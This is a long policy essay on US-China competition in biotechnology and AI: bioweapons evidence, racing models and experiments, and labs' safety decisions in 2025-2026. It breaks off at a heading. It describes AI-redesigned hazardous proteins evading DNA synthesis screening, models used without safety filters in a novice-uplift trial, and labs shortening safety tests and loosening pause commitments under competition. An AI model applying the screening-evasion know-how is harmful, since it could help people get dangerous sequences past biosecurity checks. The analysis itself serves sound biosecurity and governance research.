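A court case has shown how weak the evidence against a company can be. In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on its list of Chinese military companies, which is one of two routes to a BIOSECURE ban. Customers cancelled contracts within weeks, and a judge suspended the listing in August. According to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, the Pentagon had cited a 5.32% stake held by a state aviation company's fund, but that figure was the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi AppTec. The fund owned closer to 0.001% of the company. The ruling is preliminary, and the budget office can still name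 WuXi AppTec by the other route.

Washington has acted on different grounds against BGI, a large gene-sequencing company based in Shenzhen. In October 2026 it banned imports from BGI and two affiliates over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, according to *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (Tang, 2026). BGI denied using forced labour, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "bullying".

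Also that month, China restricted the transfer of ownership of certain technologies, including cell and gene therapies, and a week later the US Treasury proposed to ban many American investments in Chinese biotechnology. BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals* reports that both governments exempted licensing deals. Licensing is the largest commercial link between the two countries' biotechnology industries.

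### Industrial strength and biological weapons

The commissioners move quickly from drug companies to warfare, writing that they have "every reason to believe" that the Communist Party will weaponise biotechnology and warning of genetically enhanced "super-soldiers". They cite genetic surveillance of Uyghurs, a Chinese scientist who produced gene-edited babies in 2018, and China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces. The surveillance is a serious abuse of human rights, but it isn't evidence of a biological weapon. China imprisoned the scientist. The policy gives the armed forces access to civilian research but doesn't show how they use it. In *U.S. vs. China*, NSCEB even claims that any Chinese advance in biotechnology directly enhances military strength, a claim so broad that it would cover a new cancer drug.

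The Treasury's proposal has a similar problem. It puts dangerous toxins in the same category of prohibited technology as vaccines, biofuels and laboratory robots, according to Legal 500's *Treasury Proposes To Include Biotechnology As Prohibited Technology Under COINS Act* (2026). There may be good economic reasons to restrict investment in all of these, but only a few have much to do with weapons.

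A lead in biotechnology is neither necessary nor sufficient for a biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous one although its civilian biotechnology was far behind America's. It did so after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, so membership is weak evidence of compliance. A strong industry provides trained people, factories and equipment that a government could later misuse, but also vaccines and treatments that would limit the harm from an attack.

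In its 2024 report on arms-control compliance, the State Department accuses China of biological activities with possible weapons applications, questions toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes, and finds too little information to establish that China eliminated a biological weapons programme it is believed to have had. The department claims that Russia and North Korea have active offensive programmes, but does not make that claim about China. China denies ever having developed biological weapons.

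China has made its own accusations. In March 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought Covid to Wuhan. Two years later the ministry repeated Russian claims about American military biological work in Ukraine and alleged that the United States controlled 336 laboratories worldwide. Chinese officials have repeatedly demanded an inspection of Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland.

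Parts of these stories are true. The Pentagon openly paid for work at Ukrainian laboratories to secure dangerous samples and detect outbreaks, and American health officials suspended research at Fort Detrick in 2019 because of safety failures. Neither fact shows that a weapons programme exists. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN knew of no such programme in Ukraine.

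Published research, budgets and safety records don't show what a laboratory's staff intend, and research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon. The convention has no inspectors, so outsiders have little other evidence. China often points out that the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. A member can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but both countries have a veto there. The public evidence therefore supports suspicion about Chinese military research, but it doesn't establish that either country has a biological weapons programme today.

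An October 2026 bill would require the Pentagon to assess how adversaries use biotechnology for military purposes, including any development of biological agents, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (2026). Such an assessment would be more useful than inferring weapons development from licensing deals, though much of it would probably be secret.

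### Can redesigned proteins get past DNA makers?

Companies that make DNA commonly use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, as part of synthesis screening, which also includes checks on customers. A biological design tool can weaken this screening by proposing a protein whose sequence looks different from that of a dangerous one but which might do the same thing.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, 2025), a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign hazardous proteins on a computer and ran the results through biosecurity screening software. The team generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and thousands got through.

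The researchers then worked with DNA makers and screening specialists to repair the software. Horvitz says in *The Paraphrase Project* that four commercial DNA companies took part. According to GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. That figure doesn't cover everything the AI produced.

Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked. The study is therefore good evidence of a flaw in the software but much weaker evidence that anyone could have exploited it. The repair is encouraging because it was quick and didn't require restricting the design tools, but the software still relies on resemblance to known hazards. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous a significant challenge. Checks on customers would help here because they don't depend on recognising the sequence.

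### What happened when novices used AI

Frontier models outperform experts on some written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. They measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have.

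They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence modelling the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

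Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is nearly uninformative. Three more successes in the AI group would have moved its success rate from about a fifth below the internet group's to more than a third above it. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

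The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. People with AI also got through more of the steps in the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get more information from the data. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a modest harm to more than double the chance of success, though the model puts the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The model's direct estimate for the core sequence is 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.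 Multiplying 1.4 by itself three times would be the wrong way to calculate that effect.

Model refusals are unlikely to explain the small effect, because the participants used versions without the usual safety filters. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and that beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show manual techniques.

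### What the two tests say about 2026 models and about states

The trial is a baseline for models from mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only on day 28. A model that made fewer mistakes about sequences and materials could remove an obstacle that stopped many participants, while helping much less with poor manual technique. Better tools and more practice with AI could also help beginners. No comparable trial of 2026 models has been published, so the evidence does not support a confident claim that they are safe or that they make beginners dangerous. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

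In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and the participants never had to combine the steps into a complete project. A beginner working alone would have to do all of this without attracting attention.

Neither test provides much evidence about a state weapons programme. A government can employ experienced biologists, who are better at noticing a model's mistakes and asking useful questions. It can also make its own DNA, so screening by commercial suppliers wouldn't stop it. AI may well help a state programme more than it helps beginners, but no public experiment measures this. The tests are mostly relevant to individuals and small groups, who threaten both countries.

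### Screening rules and laboratory safeguards

Gene synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium check both sequences and customers, and the consortium says they represent about 80% of the world's capacity. One member, GenScript, has major operations in China. Small companies outside the consortium can screen less, and may attract customers with lower prices or fewer questions.

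The American government issued rules on screening DNA orders for federally funded buyers in 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised a screening requirement with real enforcement, but at the end of that year no federal law yet required all DNA makers to screen their orders. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, is broader. It sorts biotechnology research by risk and provides for tracking important equipment and biological materials, but it doesn't set out how a company should check a DNA order. American guidance on screening is more detailed.

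American AI companies have introduced more safeguards of their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra filters for biological questions because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make a weapon. Two months later, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology, meaning it might give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Both companies presented these decisions as precautions.

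Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models in the trial. The modest result doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong, because the company's threshold depended on whether it could rule out serious help, and the trial's results are also too uncertain to rule that out. But crossing such a threshold is not evidence that beginners can make weapons.

Chinese researchers take the risk seriously too. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models. It found that none had crossed its red lines, but it couldn't rule out that most had reached its warning level for biological and chemical risks. Chinese companies publish less about what they would do at such a level. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, claimed in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous biological information.

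The larger difference comes from China's open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's filters. The Chinese safety framework recommends keeping dangerous data out of training, and some evidence suggests that this works. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained on filtered text were much harder to retrain for dangerous biology, though they could still use such information if somebody supplied it in a prompt.

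Specialised design tools have fewer protections in both countries. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only about 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. One American exception is Evo 2, whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Legal 500's *Outbound And Down* (2026) reports that American rules already bar investors from financing certain Chinese models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's AI safety law. These rules restrict funding for the models but do not make them safer.

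### Why a shared hazard has produced little cooperation

An engineered epidemic would reach both countries, so each has a strong interest in the other's precautions. The two countries have cooperated at a technical level. In 2021, scientists from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct. In 2017, China also joined the international body that sets standards for drug trials, and it now accepts some foreign trial data.

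Cooperation on drug-trial standards is easier because companies save money when one trial satisfies regulators in several countries, and nobody has to open a military laboratory. Biosecurity offers companies much less profit, and governments fear that sharing details of a weakness would help the other side exploit it. Officials will also get little credit for preventing an accident or attack.

Covid has made this worse. The commissioners accuse China of withholding information and samples early in the pandemic. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a Chinese laboratory for the virus, and within two weeks the Chinese government published a paper suggesting that the virus might have started in the United States. Investigators can work quickly only if the country where an outbreak began shares samples, and each government now has reason to expect blame if it shares them.

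Even so, the commissioners want the United States to work on biosecurity standards with other countries, "including China where prudent". Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. He gave no technical details, and AI alone can't force a government to open its laboratories to inspection.

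The Microsoft-led study suggests a more modest form of cooperation. DNA makers and screening specialists repaired a shared weakness without publishing everything needed to exploit it, and the researchers restricted access to the most sensitive data. American and Chinese suppliers could update their software in the same way and warn each other about customers they had refused, which would extend the American plan's data-sharing to Chinese companies. The restrictions on Chinese biotechnology will make such contact harder, because American companies that fear losing federal contracts have a reason to avoid Chinese firms altogether.

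## Racing and safety in a formal model and a laboratory experiment

Two governments that share a danger can make it worse if each fears falling behind the other. Researchers can't rerun the competition between the United States and China to see whether it makes AI less safe, so they have studied the question with mathematical models and, more recently, experiments with paid participants.

### A race in which safety costs speed

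The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, an Oxford University technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a certain capability, which it can't change.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
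- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, each loser gets 1 − *e*.

The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 when a team doesn't care who wins and 1 when it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

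Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. The leader's choice of safety then depends on what the second team would do:

1. To overtake the leader, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*.
2. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, because its AI works with that probability.
3. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*.
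4. The second team therefore stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which means that *s* is at most *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) also uses it.

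| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the top row, the second team could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, and winning that way would be worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the team gains nothing by overtaking.

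### Wider leads and less hostility

In the formula, either a wider lead or less enmity makes the leader safer. This supports both chip controls, which are meant to widen the lead, and talks with Beijing, which could reduce enmity, though people in Washington often treat the two policies as alternatives.

But safety depends on the ratio of *d* to *e*, so a policy that widens the lead can still raise the risk of disaster if it also increases enmity. If it raised *d* from 0.2 to 0.25 and *e* from 0.5 to 0.7, the risk would rise from 60% to 64%. Chip controls might have this effect, since Beijing resents them, but nobody has measured enmity between the two countries.

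The lead is also hard to put into the formula, because *d* is the lead divided by the delay that complete safety would cause, and nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe. The American lead in hacking is roughly half a year. If complete safety would delay the leader by a year, *d* is 0.5. If it would take five years, *d* is 0.1. With enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is zero in the first case and 80% in the second.

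This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead would give the leader time for safety. He also thinks that a Chinese victory would be terrible, which implies that *e* is close to 1. To remove the risk, the leader then needs a lead as large as all the capability it would give up by taking full precautions. Greater fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a reason to be less confident that a modest lead will make AI safe.

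The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The leader spends its lead on safety.** It does so in the model because it knows the exact risk and loses everything in a disaster. A government that underestimated the danger could have a huge lead and still take few precautions.
- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** That is a reasonable assumption if the winner gets a decisive superintelligence. It is a poor one for hacking or biology, where a model that is half a year behind can do serious harm.
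- **Safety always costs speed.** Some safety work also makes a product more reliable, which helps to sell it.
- **The teams choose only once.** As *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, a static race leaves out whether firms can observe each other and coordinate over time. Two governments that have to deal with each other for decades can reward restraint and punish cheating.

Bova and colleagues use the model to test a way of reducing enmity called a "windfall clause", in which every company promises in advance to donate part of its profits from transformative AI to good causes. Companies then have less to fear from losing. If everyone valued the donations as much as a victory of their own, a promise to give away half the prize would cut an enmity of 0.5 to 0.25. With a lead of 0.2, that would reduce the risk from 60% to 20%.

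States could make a similar promise to share the benefits of AI, but it would be hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winning company might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A country with a decisive military advantage would have even less to fear from breaking its promise.

### Does it help to know how close the rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the average risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

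| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance of every team's capability is safest because teams that discover they are nearly equal cut their safety almost to nothing. However, governments can't choose this ignorance when anyone can test the rival's public models. In practice, they must choose between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's, and which is safer depends on the amount of enmity and on how much capability matters.

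Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled states that compete to use a dangerous new military technology. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger, so public information is less risky than private information. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

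Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a stronger reason for openness in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms keep deciding how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms face a growing risk of disaster. "Pacing", in which both firms hold back, is harder to sustain when they can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

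These results are compatible because they concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when a team learns how strong its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped cooperating. For the United States and China, news that the other side's best model is nearly as good could make the race more dangerous, whereas proof that the other side has paused a training run should make it safer. But inspectors who could verify a pause would probably also learn how strong the rival was.

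### More rivals and a shared danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually increase the danger because they shrink the leading team's lead over the second. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that lead averages 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

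In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that splitting an industry into more firms raises the risk. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a more fragmented industry puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it achieves AGI. A firm might keep going because the others will continue whether or not it stops.

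Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it raises the risk of disaster on one side of the critical number and lowers it on the other. This complicates the safety case for chip controls, because a chip shortage would delay AGI in this model but could also leave firms with fewer resources for safety.

The reasoning in these models suggests that counting only two competitors, the United States and China, is misleading, because several companies in each country also compete with one another. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other unless it also bound the companies. Neither model implies that the two countries should merge their AI projects.

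*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines how the country that is behind, the laggard, behaves. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The dangerous case is therefore a strong laggard facing a very hostile leader. China is closer to this description than most countries that trail the United States in AI.

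Fudenberg and Koh find that danger can discourage racing. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race forever, and when it is high, perpetual racing is unstable. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. This resembles the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. The model also implies that better evidence about the danger could change behaviour without a treaty, if both sides believed it.

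Fear of a shared disaster slows companies less if each one counts only part of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this problem from competition for customers. In its model, safety knowledge grows with time, so a delay makes each later stage of development less dangerous. A company that hurries gets earlier profits and a better chance of leading the market, and in an industry of three companies it counts only a third of the danger it adds.

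Gan's main example has three companies and begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If the companies race, they take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

These numbers are a worked example rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan adjusts the strength of competition until the model produces that speed, so the example can't show that competition makes real companies fast. The common rule would leave companies only 0.06% of their computing power for making models more capable, which is close to a ban. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would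 still be 47%.

Gan's comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals, though they depend on the same model:

- If one company slows down alone, it achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.
- If every company raises the share of computing it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%, because they respond by racing faster.
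- If every company published its findings about capabilities at once, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule.

Chinese open-weight models don't meet the condition for that last result. Their developers publish the finished models but not everything they learn while building them, and the leading American companies publish much less. Gan also leaves foreign rivals out of the formal model. An American company that shared its findings with every American competitor would also be sharing them with Chinese companies.

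### The experiment

All these models assume that teams calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead studied how people behaved. They recruited volunteers online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also earned points, as follows:

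| Points for the player | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. After each round, the players could see each other's choice, progress and risk.

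A winner who had chosen Unsafe could have a "setback" and lose all the points from the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but a player who lost the race didn't.

In a nine-round game, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even in the 90% group. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect only about 27 points each in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the 10% group they can expect 61 each, slightly more than if both play safe, so choosing Unsafe there isn't reckless.

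### What the players did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. They chose Unsafe 58% of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players in the 90% group to choose Unsafe less often than those in the 60% group, but the rates were nearly identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

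The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the other two groups played. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, though one caption in the paper reverses this difference. But this group played months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, so it is weak evidence that lower risk led people to choose Unsafe more often.

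The most interesting results come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they didn't predict and can more easily be fooled by chance. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For players in an average position who had just played Safe themselves, the coefficient in the fullest version of the analysis is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. Such a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

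That effect is weaker in a different statistical model in the paper's supplement, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout the game. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.3, and just misses the usual threshold for significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players liked to take risks.

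### Did falling behind make players less safe?

The paper's title overstates its evidence. The effect of a player's position depended on what happened in the previous round. The table below combines the coefficients from the fullest analysis.

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | Falls by about 26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | Falls by about 8% |
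| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | Rises by about 19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | Rises by about 23% |

Players who were behind took more risks after a round in which both had played safe. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were less likely than players who were ahead to choose Unsafe again. The result in the top row is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. There is stronger evidence that the effect of position depends on a player's own last move (p = 0.011).

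In a simpler analysis that ignores these combinations, players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on. Unsafe choices also move a player forward, so people who prefer them tend to end up in the lead, which would explain the difference. To find out how falling behind affects players' choices, the researchers would have to give some players a head start at random.

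Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population in which players imitate successful strategies, such as copying the rival's last move. The model roughly reproduces the differences between the groups. But the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the results, and the model fits best when behaviour is highly random, so it adds little evidence about why people acted as they did.

### What paid volunteers can show about states and laboratories

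The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Showing this would require a comparison group who could win the same prize without competing. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the risk, not the competition.

A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The loser was unaffected by either a rival's setback or a rival's safe victory, which corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the 2016 model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that matters most for the United States and China, in which one side's mistake could harm both.

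The players also had much better information than governments do. They saw at once whether their rival had been safe, whereas an American official can only guess what precautions a Chinese laboratory has taken. If people copy what they believe a rival is doing, a false report that the rival has cut corners could be enough to start a race. The experiment didn't test this, but testing it would be a useful next step.

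A £2 prize may not have made people think hard, which could explain why the 60% and 90% groups behaved alike. An AI laboratory has safety staff, investors, lawyers and a reputation, and a government has rival agencies that argue over each decision. These could make either more cautious than a volunteer, or much less cautious if everyone involved wanted to win. The experiment makes it plausible that leaders would respond to a rival's visible risk-taking by taking more risks themselves, but it can't show how strongly they would respond.

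### How experts rate the danger

Experts consider competition one of the more serious AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The specialists rated 24 risks for the following five years, including "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

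Competitive dynamics, dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 7% chance if they took practical and affordable precautions. This drop was one of the largest for any risk, so the experts may consider racing easier to reduce than most dangers. The drop may also be larger because the first estimate was higher.

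These percentages are opinions, and nobody has measured how often competition leads to catastrophe. The definition of a catastrophe was also broad. It included more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. When all the experts could name their three biggest concerns, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five.

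Some of the people involved in the ratings also did the research on racing. Han, who helped run the experiment, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has warned about talk of a race since 2018, co-wrote the study, and many of its co-authors also served as its experts. Cave, who wrote the 2018 warning with Ó hÉigeartaigh, took part too. The study is good evidence that concern about racing is common among specialists, but it doesn't independently confirm that they are right.

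## What laboratories and governments did under competitive pressure in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 AI companies rewrote their safety policies, paused training and held back models, while politicians argued over whether to regulate the companies. Comparing these decisions with concerns about racing means asking whether each one weakened safety work, whether anyone gave a rival as the reason, and whether that rival was American or Chinese.

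| Decision | Effect on safety work | Rival given as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI brings releases forward, January 2025 | Unknown | DeepSeek |
| OpenAI shortens its tests, reported April 2025 | Weaker, according to people involved | American companies |
| OpenAI changes its safety policy, April 2025 | Allows lower requirements | Any developer with a riskier model |
| Republicans try to block state AI laws, 2025 | Fewer legal duties | China |
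| Anthropic changes its safety policy, February 2026 | Drops a promise to pause | Any close competitor |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Stronger | None |
| Trump refuses to slow AI down, September 2026 | No limit on pace | China |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Stronger | None |

### Shorter tests and looser promises

The clearest case of a Chinese company speeding up an American one came in January 2025. After DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He didn't say OpenAI would test them less, and there is no public evidence that it did.

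The evidence that safety testing became shorter relates to competition among American companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, released in 2025. Eight people familiar with the process described the tests as less thorough, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

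OpenAI is partly right, since software can put thousands of questions to a model in a few hours, but automated questions mainly find problems that somebody has already thought of. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, also complained that it had relatively little time with o3.

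Within days of that report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, which left propaganda to be governed by OpenAI's rules for users.

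Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since October 2024. The reasoning behind both is that one company's caution prevents little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That reasoning makes sense for misuse but is much weaker for loss of control, because every additional system that escapes adds to the danger.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further by weakening its promise to pause development if it couldn't make a model adequately safe. Semafor, a news site, reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which help outsiders notice a problem but don't stop the training. This is the strongest documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself made the commitment depend on its lead over rivals,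 which could be from any country.

### China as an argument against regulation

American politicians and companies mention China most often when they discuss laws. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rival. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the White House about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

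Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if three assumptions are true:

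- The country that moves faster keeps its lead long enough to benefit from it.
- Safety rules slow development substantially.
- The extra speed makes the country safer, even after counting the dangers of unregulated AI.

He rejects all three. He answers the first by pointing out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. His opponents can fairly reply that a short lead makes speed more important, because a country has to keep moving to stay in front. But acting on that argument means giving up the rules permanently for an advantage of a few months.

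Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is weaker because much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. Having to cut emissions may lead a car maker to discover a better engine, but having to stop training for two weeks mostly just delays a laboratory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

His best argument is the one against the third assumption. America's adversaries can also use a model released without safeguards, so deregulation meant to help America defeat a rival can arm that rival.

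Qian adds that many popular claims about China's advantages are wrong or have little to do with frontier models. For example, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite worries that Chinese researchers are leaving America. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI, since new worries about China can always replace the old ones.

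### The Hugging Face break-in

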